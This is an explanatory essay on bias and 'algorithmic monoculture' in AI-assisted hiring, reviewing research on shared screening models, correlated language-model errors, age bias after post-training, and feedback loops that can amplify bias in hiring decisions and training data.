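The participants in the résumé experiment were not choosing colleagues, and nobody lost a job because of their decisions. A manager who has to work with the new supervisor may read résumés more carefully than they did, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications may have less time for each one than the participants, who had about a minute.

The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker one. Using its advice to break the tie was reasonable for anyone who did not suspect racial bias. The experiment does not show whether people would reject a clearly stronger candidate because an AI preferred someone else.

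Wilson and colleagues also excluded 345 of the 2,300 trials because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so some of these participants may have been ignoring its advice. Excluding these trials could make people seem more likely to follow the AI than they were.

The simulated AI was also far more biased than most current models appear to be. Even its moderate version favoured one group about three times as often as the other, while recent hiring audits have mostly found gaps of a few percentage points or none. If reviewers copy a current model's preferences at the same rate, their decisions would reproduce only a small gap. But a small gap is harder to catch. If a model's invitation rate is two points lower for women, a manager who reads 150 applications from women will see about three fewer invitations, a difference that could easily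 be due to chance.

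## What happens when many employers use the same model?

If Donna applies for ten similar jobs and a different recruiter reads each application, the two-year gap on her résumé may put off one recruiter but not the next. If all ten companies use the same model, it may give her the same low score ten times. A manager who checks the model's scores at one company wouldn't notice this, because they see only that company's applications.

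Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations making decisions with the same model or closely related ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Critics mainly fear systemic exclusion, where a person is rejected by every organisation they apply to.

### Ten employers and one verdict

Suppose employers call back 25% of applicants from group A and 24% from group B, and everyone applies to the same ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is:

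Group A: 0.75^10 = 0.056, or 5.6%

Group B: 0.76^10 = 0.064, or 6.4%

Now suppose all ten employers use one model that gives each applicant the same verdict everywhere. Anyone it rejects gets ten rejections, so 75% of group A and 76% of group B get no callbacks. The average number of callbacks is still 2.5 per person in group A and 2.4 in group B, but about a quarter of the applicants now get all of them.

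Sharing the model greatly increases exclusion in both groups but barely changes the gap between them. The gap is widest when only some of the employers share a model:

| How the ten employers decide | Group A with no callback | Group B with no callback | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decide separately | 5.6% | 6.4% | 0.8 |
| Five share a model | 17.8% | 19.3% | 1.5 |
| Eight share a model | 42.2% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
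| All ten share a model | 75% | 76% | 1.0 |

Real hiring decisions fall between these two extremes. Recruiters at different companies often make similar decisions because they like and dislike the same things, and a weak application will disappoint most of them. Companies that buy the same software can still make different decisions because they may set different cutoffs or adapt it to different jobs. The example also assumes that an employer calls back the same share of applicants whatever other employers do.

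### One company that screened for 156 employers

The best evidence from real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates for 156 employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions.

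Pymetrics assessed applicants using online games, not résumés, and did not use language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that were supposed to reveal traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees played from how random people in pymetrics's database played. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. It recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications.

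Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the overall rates pass the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and overall rates can hide unfairness. If a company recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still be equal.

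Bommasani and colleagues therefore checked each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's rate fell below the four-fifths threshold and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32%. These positions attracted a lot of applications:

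| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact on the group | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Adverse impact by sex was rare, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. The racial gaps appeared even though the games did not explicitly include race and pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model. The records do not show why the gaps arose. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

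### How often the same person lost everywhere

Of the people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have been rejected for all four and about 0.02% for all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others. But Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

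The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 of them. Most applicants could not have been rejected more than once in these data, since 84% applied through pymetrics only once.

The company kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so someone who had played badly took the same results to the next employer. In 42 cases, more than one company used exactly the same model, which would give an applicant the same score at each of them. But few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies, so most of the excess probably came from different models that gave similar scores to the same results.

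For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the callbacks from Kline, Rose and Walters's audit of 108 large US companies. They treated fictitious applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. Of the "people" with ten applications, 3.2% got no callback, compared with an expected 6.4% if the companies had decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra exclusion at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening.

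This comparison is weaker than it looks. The audit's fictitious applicants were equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in appeal, and ten recruiters deciding separately might also have all rejected the weakest. Some of the audited companies probably used screening software too, so the audit does not represent purely human decisions.

Applicants were not necessarily worse off with pymetrics, either. After four applications, 28.9% of the fictitious applicants had no callback, while 10% of the real applicants had no recommendation. These figures are not directly comparable, because a recommendation is easier to get than a callback. The study shows that the same people were rejected repeatedly more often than pymetrics's rejection rates would predict, but it does not show that a shared supplier excluded more people than other ways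 of hiring.

To test whether the excluded applicants could have succeeded by applying elsewhere, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for 495 jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also limited each person to models that had assessed some of the same applicants. Under that limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. A recommendation would only have put their application in front of a recruiter.

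### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers that use language models can choose from many suppliers, which should protect applicants if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using answers from more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, mistakes matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

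Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So if employers all buy the most accurate models, they may end up with similar judgements even if they buy from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers scored some of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human scores, because one odd human score makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

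They then simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 companies, the share of applicants who got no interview depended on how the companies ranked them:

- If all the companies ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview.
- When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.
- If all the companies used the same model, 75% would get none.

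Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left far more exclusion than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can agree because they share a flaw or because the question is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two collections of test answers with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study.

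But the adjustment can hide a real problem. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. When they added models from other companies, which could answer some of those questions, the agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. These two experiments alone cannot show which explanation is right.

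This dispute is about why the models agree. An applicant whom 20 models reject gets no interview, whatever the reason. But the reason matters for deciding whether the rejection was a mistake, because any competent recruiter would reject someone with none of the required skills.

### Do models share biases against the same groups?

Single-model audits have mostly found small gaps by race and sex, often in favour of Black applicants and women. A bias could still exclude a group if many models share it. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for shared biases in ten models from ten organisations, including Google, Nvidia and Alibaba. All ten were small enough to run on a single chip, and the researchers tested each one before and after post-training.

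The models chose which of two candidates to interview for a job, based on short profiles with a job title, degree, graduation year and skills. The researchers changed one candidate's name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation year to suggest an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They wrote ten pairs of profiles for each of 76 occupations and swapped the order of the candidates to cancel out any preference based on position.

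After post-training, all ten models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training shifted choices against older candidates by an average of 3.6 points, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, the only model whose intermediate versions were available, most of the shift occurred when the developers trained the model on examples of good answers.

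Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If every model had tossed a coin, this would have happened to about 1% of candidates. The actual rates were much higher:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

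The groups in the table combine race, sex and age, but age accounted for most of the difference after post-training. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

Most of the rise in exclusion was unrelated to demographic bias. Post-training made the models' assessments of candidates' qualifications much more similar, but their preferences for particular groups only slightly more so. Their choices also depended more on how closely a candidate's skills and past job titles matched the vacancy. An employer would want both changes, but they make a candidate with a slightly weaker profile who is rejected by one model less likely to be selected by another.

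Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio between the two rates fell from nearly three to less than two.

The study is better evidence that the models share a bias than of how many people that bias would exclude. The models had to choose between two candidates, so all ten could reject a reasonable candidate who was paired with a stronger one. When the models rated one candidate at a time, exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across groups before post-training and from 47% to 55% after it. Older candidates again did worst, but the overall rate clearly depends on the task and on what counts as a rejection.

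### Why companies might choose the same model anyway

Companies may adopt a shared model even when they would hire better people without it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a mathematical model of two companies that hire one person each, in random order. Each company can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain that independent recruiters together can bring more information to the market than one algorithm does.

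For example, suppose there are three candidates, one good and two equally poor. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Each company's recruiter is less accurate, ranking the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently.

If both companies use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices. They miss the good candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, so one of them hires the good candidate 85% of the time.

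If both companies rely on their own recruiters, the first misses the good candidate 40% of the time. When it does, the second company chooses between the good candidate and one poor one. Its recruiter gets this wrong 30% of the time, which is the 20% of cases where the recruiter ranks the good candidate last plus half of the 20% where the recruiter ranks the good candidate second. Both companies miss the good candidate 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), so one of them hires the good candidate 88% of the time.

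The less accurate recruiters do better together, yet neither company has a reason to give up the algorithm:

| | Company 1 hires the good candidate | Company 2 hires the good candidate | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Only company 2 uses it | 40.5% | 50.5% | 91% |
| Neither uses it | 44% | 44% | 88% |

If company 1 goes back to its recruiter while company 2 keeps the algorithm, company 1's chance falls by two points and company 2's rises by eight. If neither uses the algorithm, each could gain 6.5 points by adopting it.

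The loss in this example is small, and later work proved a limit on how large such a loss can be. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each company chooses what is best for itself, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. Their proof covers any number of companies and sources of advice.

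That guarantee requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A model that regularly ranks strong older candidates below weaker young ones would break this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens as the bias grows, and disappears when the bias is unlimited. They also measure value to employers, so even a perfect score would not mean that applicants had a fair share of the jobs.

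### Does a shared ranking leave more people without work?

Raghavan, who helped start this line of research, now thinks that critics have exaggerated the danger. He and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that companies have limited vacancies and that nobody can fill two full-time jobs at once. If one company hires the top candidate, the next has to hire someone else, and its first choice may then be the first company's runner-up, even though both use the same ranking.

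Suppose 40 people apply to the ten employers in the opening example, and each employer has one vacancy. About 94% of applicants get at least one callback when the employers decide separately, but only about 25% do when they share a model. Either way, if every vacancy is filled, ten people find work and 30 do not. The 75% in the opening example is therefore the share of applicants who get no callback, not a rise in unemployment.

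The argument depends on employers continuing down the list until they fill their vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model would exclude more people if every company hired only those above a fixed score, but they see no reason why sharing software would lead companies to create fewer jobs. They also acknowledge that companies may waste time pursuing the same few candidates and that some searches could fail as a result.

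The pymetrics figures mostly support them on this point. Pymetrics used a fixed cutoff, but the average position had 2,404 applications, and about 1,400 of those would have passed at the average recommendation rate. Employers with that many recommended applicants were unlikely to leave a job empty because of the cutoff, so the models mainly affected who was considered rather than how many people were hired.

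The philosopher Kathleen Creel objects that applicants rejected by screening software never had a chance at the job, because a person considers only those who pass. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that fails to reach the play-offs still had a chance when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, but think it is usually worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. This seems right for a single application, but someone who has applied to ten companies without an answer could learn what to improve from even one interview.

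### Who loses when the number of jobs stays the same

Even if the total number of people without work stays the same, one group may bear more of the loss. Hedden and Raghavan consider whether a shared ranking makes it more likely that every member of a group ends up without a job. They find that the answer depends on what we assume:

- If all rankings are random, a shared ranking and separate rankings are equally likely to exclude a whole group.
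- If every available model puts some group at the very bottom, a shared model is certain to exclude one whole group when there are too few jobs to reach it. Separate models may put different groups at the bottom, so some members of each group can still find work.
- If no model is that extreme, a shared ranking cannot exclude a whole group. Separate rankings still could, through an unlucky combination of choices.

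They conclude that sharing a model does not clearly increase the risk. But a group can suffer serious harm long before all of its members are out of work. Suppose 50 older and 50 younger people, equally qualified, compete for 50 jobs. A shared model with a moderate age bias might give 20 jobs to the older group and 30 to the younger one. That would leave 60% of the older applicants without work, compared with 40% of the younger ones. If half of the companies instead used a model with an equally strong preference for older people, each group would get about 25 jobs.

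Using different models therefore helps a disadvantaged group when the models' biases differ. Kline and colleagues found that some US companies favoured men while others favoured women. If all these companies used a single model that favoured men, women would lose their advantage at the companies that had favoured them. Using different models gives much less protection when the models share a bias. All ten models in the study by Bone and colleagues were biased against older applicants, so an older applicant would face the same disadvantage at each company even if the companies had bought from ten different suppliers.

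A shared ranking can also affect which job people get. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all the companies used the same model, the people who found work got jobs nearer the top of their own preference lists, because the highest-ranked applicants had offers from every company and could choose. But lower-ranked applicants have to choose from the jobs that are left, so a biased model could push a group into worse jobs without lowering its employment rate.

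### Can applicants recover from a bad score?

Applying to more companies helps less when they all use the same model. In the same simulation, when companies ranked applicants at random, people who applied to 30 companies were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one. When the companies all used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in this, because wealthier people can often send more applications. But it also makes it harder for a person to make up for an unfair score by applying elsewhere.

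Employers that share a model could also keep the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good model would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate models can also reject the same person repeatedly. Whether a model responds to such changes depends on its design. An applicant who did poorly on pymetrics' games could not replace the results for 330 days.

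Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many models into one that averages their scores, as an alternative to keeping companies' models separate. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers using the combined ranking selected slightly better people than employers using separate rankings, and both did better than employers sharing an ordinary ranking. However, the simulations made each ranking's errors random and independent. Averaging cancels errors of that kind, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, such as underrating older applicants. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that collecting so many judgements would always be practical.

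### Where there are no vacancies to fill

The argument about fixed vacancies applies less well outside hiring. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because lenders have roughly fixed amounts of money to lend. But a lender that rejects everyone above a certain level of risk could make fewer loans. If all such lenders shared a model that overestimated Donna's risk, they could all reject her.

The argument hardly applies to content moderation, because a platform has no quota of posts to keep, so removing one person's post does not lead it to restore someone else's. If several platforms buy the same classifier and it misclassifies a harmless post in African American English as abuse, all of them may remove it. A shared model can therefore increase the total number of people excluded here, as well as change who they are.

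### What employers never learn about the people they reject

Hedden and Raghavan think the most convincing objection to monoculture is that it can keep employers from learning that they have underrated someone. An employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them, so if every company rejects a candidate because of the same low estimate, nobody may ever discover that the estimate was wrong.

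In a simulation, companies hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, always choosing the person who looked best at the time. Companies that began with separate information made better hires overall than companies that all began with the same information, and their combined records identified the best candidates more accurately. Pooling all the separate information in one shared model worked about as well or better on both measures.

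A model can also be designed to favor people about whom it has little data. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of interview and hiring data from a large US company, in which an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates with uncertain prospects selected a more diverse group than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest estimates. The company had less data about candidates from minority backgrounds, so the estimates for them were more uncertain.

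## Can biased decisions shape the data behind later decisions?

When an employer underrates a group of applicants and stops hiring them, its records contain no new evidence that could correct the mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which today's decisions shape the data used to make later decisions or train later models. A different loop can begin when text written by a language model enters the training data of later models. Applicants can also create a loop if they expect rejection and therefore stop applying or stop learning the skills a job requires.

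Experiments have produced the first loop in people and in language models, and one company's records show how it could affect real applicants. Researchers have also made models more biased by repeatedly training them on their own output, although the bias sometimes levelled off or fell. Discouragement is harder to study because employers keep no records of people who never applied.

### How one unlucky hire can mislead a company

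Suppose 80% of warehouse supervisors do well, whether or not they have ever taken a career break. A company has hired five people with a break and five without, and four in each group did well. It then hires one more of each. The one without a break does well, but the one with a break leaves after a month because of a family move. From then on, the company hires only from the group with the better record:

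| Supervisors who did well | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| After one more hire from each group | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| After 5 further hires | 9 of 11 (82%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| After 20 further hires | 21 of 26 (81%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

If the company had also hired 20 more people with career breaks, and 16 of them had done well, that group's record would have recovered to 77%. Instead it stays at 67%, so Donna looks like a risk when she applies. The company will reconsider only if the other group's record falls below 67%, and on these assumptions there is about an 85% chance that it never will.

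Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If the company overrates a group, it hires more people from that group and soon learns that they are no better than anyone else. A low opinion lasts because the company then hires fewer people from the group and gets less evidence that could correct it.

The same thing can happen in lending. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied overestimated the risk of lending to women but still lent to them, so the error was visible in its repayment records. If it had refused those women, it would have had no repayment records to check its estimates against.

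The feedback loop weakens if the company has too many vacancies to fill from one group, or if it judges people on information that predicts performance better than a career break does. The company can also learn from other employers' experience, unless they all use the same model and so reject the same people.

### How people sorted equal groups into different jobs

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) proposed that people can form false impressions of groups just by repeating choices that have worked out well. The same three psychologists later tested whether this could also explain more complicated stereotypes, such as the belief that a group is friendly but incompetent.

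In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), 1,310 people recruited online played a hiring game. The mayor of an invented city asked them to fill 20 kinds of job, from doctor to garbage collector, with candidates from four invented groups: Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. After each choice, participants learned whether the person had succeeded, and they earned more money for better recommendations. They didn't know that every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

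Participants who made their own choices gave the groups more unequal sets of jobs than the mayor did when choosing at random for comparison participants. They also came to see the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence. Some generalised from one job to similar ones. For example, after finding that Rekus were good custodians, they also hired them as cashiers and dishwashers.

One participant gave most of the low-status, low-trust jobs to Rekus and later rated Rekus as neither competent nor warm. Candidates in this game usually succeeded, so a group could get a bad reputation from the kind of work it was given, without doing it badly.

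The participants also had no financial reason to spread the jobs more evenly. Every choice had the same chance of success, so someone who always hired Rekus as custodians earned as much on average as someone who tried every group.

In a second experiment with 807 people, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tried three ways to get participants to explore. They paid a bonus for hiring from groups the participant had rarely tried, lowered everyone's chance of success, or made two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three led to more varied hiring and, to a lesser extent, weaker stereotypes. This supports their explanation that a lack of exploration caused the unequal choices. But the participants were online workers who knew nothing about the candidates except their group, and the researchers caution against applying the results directly to real employers.

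### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to language models. Each model acted as a hiring consultant for 40 vacancies in one conversation, so it could see the results of its earlier choices. The researchers ran the task 30 times for each model and type of prompt.

They divided the jobs into four types, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. For each group, they calculated the entropy, *H*, of its jobs across the four types:

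H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of a group's jobs that are of a given type. *H* is 2 when the group's jobs are spread evenly across all four types and 0 when they are all of one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average *H* of the four groups, so a higher index means more segregation. If every group had half its jobs in one type and half in another, the index would be 1.

| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
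|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly. The most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39, well above the human score. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from past results, even when those results are due to chance.

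The group that ended up in each type of job usually changed from one run to the next, which suggests that early results in the game caused most of the pattern, rather than any associations the models already had between the invented names and particular jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent across runs than the others when it answered without written reasoning, so a fixed preference may explain part of its high score.

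Better information about candidates reduced the segregation. In a similar game about where to resettle refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A real résumé contains much more useful information than a group name, so segregation in real hiring could be far smaller than in the original game.

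Telling the models to be fair helped only some of them. A bonus for varied hiring worked best, bringing almost all the models below the score for random assignment, though Gemini remained biased. Wu and colleagues note that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups actually differed in qualifications.

These models are now at least a year old, and whether the loop occurs depends on how an employer uses them. A model that scores each application in a separate conversation can't learn something false from its last few hires. It could if the employer gave it a running record of past results or retrained it on them.

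### Screening that deliberately takes chances

A company can gather the missing evidence by interviewing some people whose prospects are uncertain. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), which Hedden and Raghavan cited in their discussion of shared models, examines this approach. It compares two algorithms using a large US company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

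The standard algorithm selected the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm also gave applicants extra credit when their estimates were uncertain. For example, one applicant might have an estimated 30% chance, with a plausible range of 25% to 35%, and another a 28% chance, with a range of 15% to 41%. The standard algorithm would pick the first applicant, while the exploring one would pick the second because the top of that applicant's range is higher. As results come in for similar applicants, the range narrows and the extra credit shrinks.

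| Who selected applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the standard one selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring one selected more. For every 1,000 interviews, the exploring algorithm would produce about 50 fewer hires than the standard one but select about 200 more Black or Hispanic applicants. It had no diversity target, only the extra credit for uncertainty. Even without data on race, ethnicity and sex, it selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

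The results come from past records, not from a trial in which the algorithms chose whom to interview. The company never learned how the applicants it didn't interview would have done, so Li, Raymond and Bergman estimated this from similar applicants it did interview. They obtained supporting results with two other methods, one of which relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient recruiters.

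Exploration also depends on fair feedback. Here, an applicant counted as a success if the company offered them a job and they accepted. If its interviewers underrated Black applicants, interviewing more of them would produce more data but not necessarily a more accurate estimate of their ability.

Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a growing number of studies suggesting that firms can hold false beliefs about minority applicants for a long time. Such beliefs would be consistent with this loop, but they could also come from biased interviews or from prejudice that evidence doesn't change. Groups can also change without a company noticing. In the 2020 working paper version of *Hiring as Exploration*, algorithms that used exploration were better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' prospects.

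### When a model's output becomes training data

A model can also affect later models by producing examples they learn from. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with a program that labels photos. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always picks the more likely label will label all the women in new photos as nurses. If people post those photos online with the program's labels, its next version will learn from the labeled photos.

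This table starts with 300 correctly labelled photos and adds 300 in each round. It shows the share of all photos labelled "nurse", although the true share is always 67%:

| How the new photos get their labels | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program labels all of them | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| The program labels half, and people correctly label the rest | 67% | 75% | 78% |
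| The program labels all of them, randomly calling two-thirds "nurse" | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If people labelled half of the new photos, the share would never rise above about 83%. Random labels would keep the overall balance right, but they would be wrong for 44% of individual photos, compared with 33% when the program always uses the label "nurse".

Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit on this process. Let *m* be the number of new examples that people label in each round, *k* the number that the model labels, and *δ* the most bias that training can add to what is already in the data. If *δ* does not grow as the data accumulate, the total increase in bias is at most:

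(m + k)/m × δ

If each round of training adds one percentage point of bias and the model labels 80% of new examples, the total increase can't exceed five points. If the model labels half of them, the limit is two points. Fresh human labels therefore limit how much bias builds up, as long as the model itself adds little in each round.

One experiment used photos of activities in which about 70% of the labelled people were women. Before any feedback, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards "male". Most of the distortion therefore came from the first round of training, and feedback made it somewhat worse.

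Other kinds of bias were more stable. In a test with animal pictures, the share labelled "dog" rose by less than one percentage point. When the language model GPT-2 learned repeatedly from its own text, the share of toxic output stayed at 14.5% with one method of choosing words and fell to 11.5% with another. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) also studied models trained on earlier models' output and concluded that this amplifies bias.

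### Newer tests with language models

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that bias could rise or fall. They gave a small Google model 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this with each new set, and the third generation contained 6,250 instructions. They used three measures of bias and reported two for every generation. One was the share of instructions whose vectors were clearly closer to typically male or typically female examples. The other was the share, among instructions that mentioned gender, that paired it with a stereotyped job.

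| Bias in the first 50 instructions | Vector measure, start to third generation | Word-pair measure, start to third generation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.0% to 10.9% | 20.0% to 34.2% |
| Medium | 18.0% to 13.4% | 46.7% to 57.9% |
| High | 27.3% to 20.3% | 54.2% to 53.5% |

On the vector measure, bias rose when it started low and fell when it started high, and Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has a natural level of 11% to 13% that its output returns to. But the instructions that started with high bias were still well above that level after three generations, and bias on the word-pair measure rose in two of the three cases. The researchers also never retrained the model, so they tested how bias passes through a chain of prompts, not how it builds up from one model to the next.

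In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly retrained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own writing. They first trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

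The researchers then had the model identify people's professions from real biographies. They calculated an index that rises as the difference between its accuracy for men and for women grows:

| Round | Continuing real openings | Writing from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on its own text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

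In the first version, the changes tended to follow existing stereotypes. The model was already better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, and both gaps grew. The widening began in the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability could have missed it.

In the second version, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The model may have treated men and women more equally because it had become worse at recognising anyone's profession.

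When Proskurina and colleagues instead restarted from the original model in each round, the index ended at 17.9 and 18.9. So three of the four versions finished with a clearly wider gap. Results on other measures were mixed. In the version that continued real openings, one bias score doubled, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

None of these experiments measured whether machine-written text on the web has made a commercial language model more biased. They show what can happen when a small model learns mostly or entirely from machine output, whereas developers can mix that output with human writing and filter out poor examples. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general loss of quality. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers were adding hidden marks to machine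 translations well before chatbots became popular, so that they could avoid training on them later. Human writing is an imperfect safeguard, though, because people can absorb a model's bias and repeat it.

Hiring data could create a similar loop without any machine-written text. *Fairness in AI* (2024) describes a system that learns from biased hiring records, makes biased recommendations and then uses those recommendations as new training data. Pymetrics trained its models on its clients' current employees. If a client hired only people whom such a model had recommended, those people would make up a growing share of the next model's training data.

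### When people stop applying

*Fairness in AI* also suggests that a system that keeps rejecting women could discourage them from applying for certain jobs. Suppose a logistics certificate costs $3,000 and can lead to a job worth an extra $10,000. If people with the certificate have a 40% chance of getting the job, the expected benefit is $4,000, so the certificate is worth getting. If Donna expects bias to reduce her chance to 25%, her expected benefit falls to $2,500, and she would be sensible not to get it.

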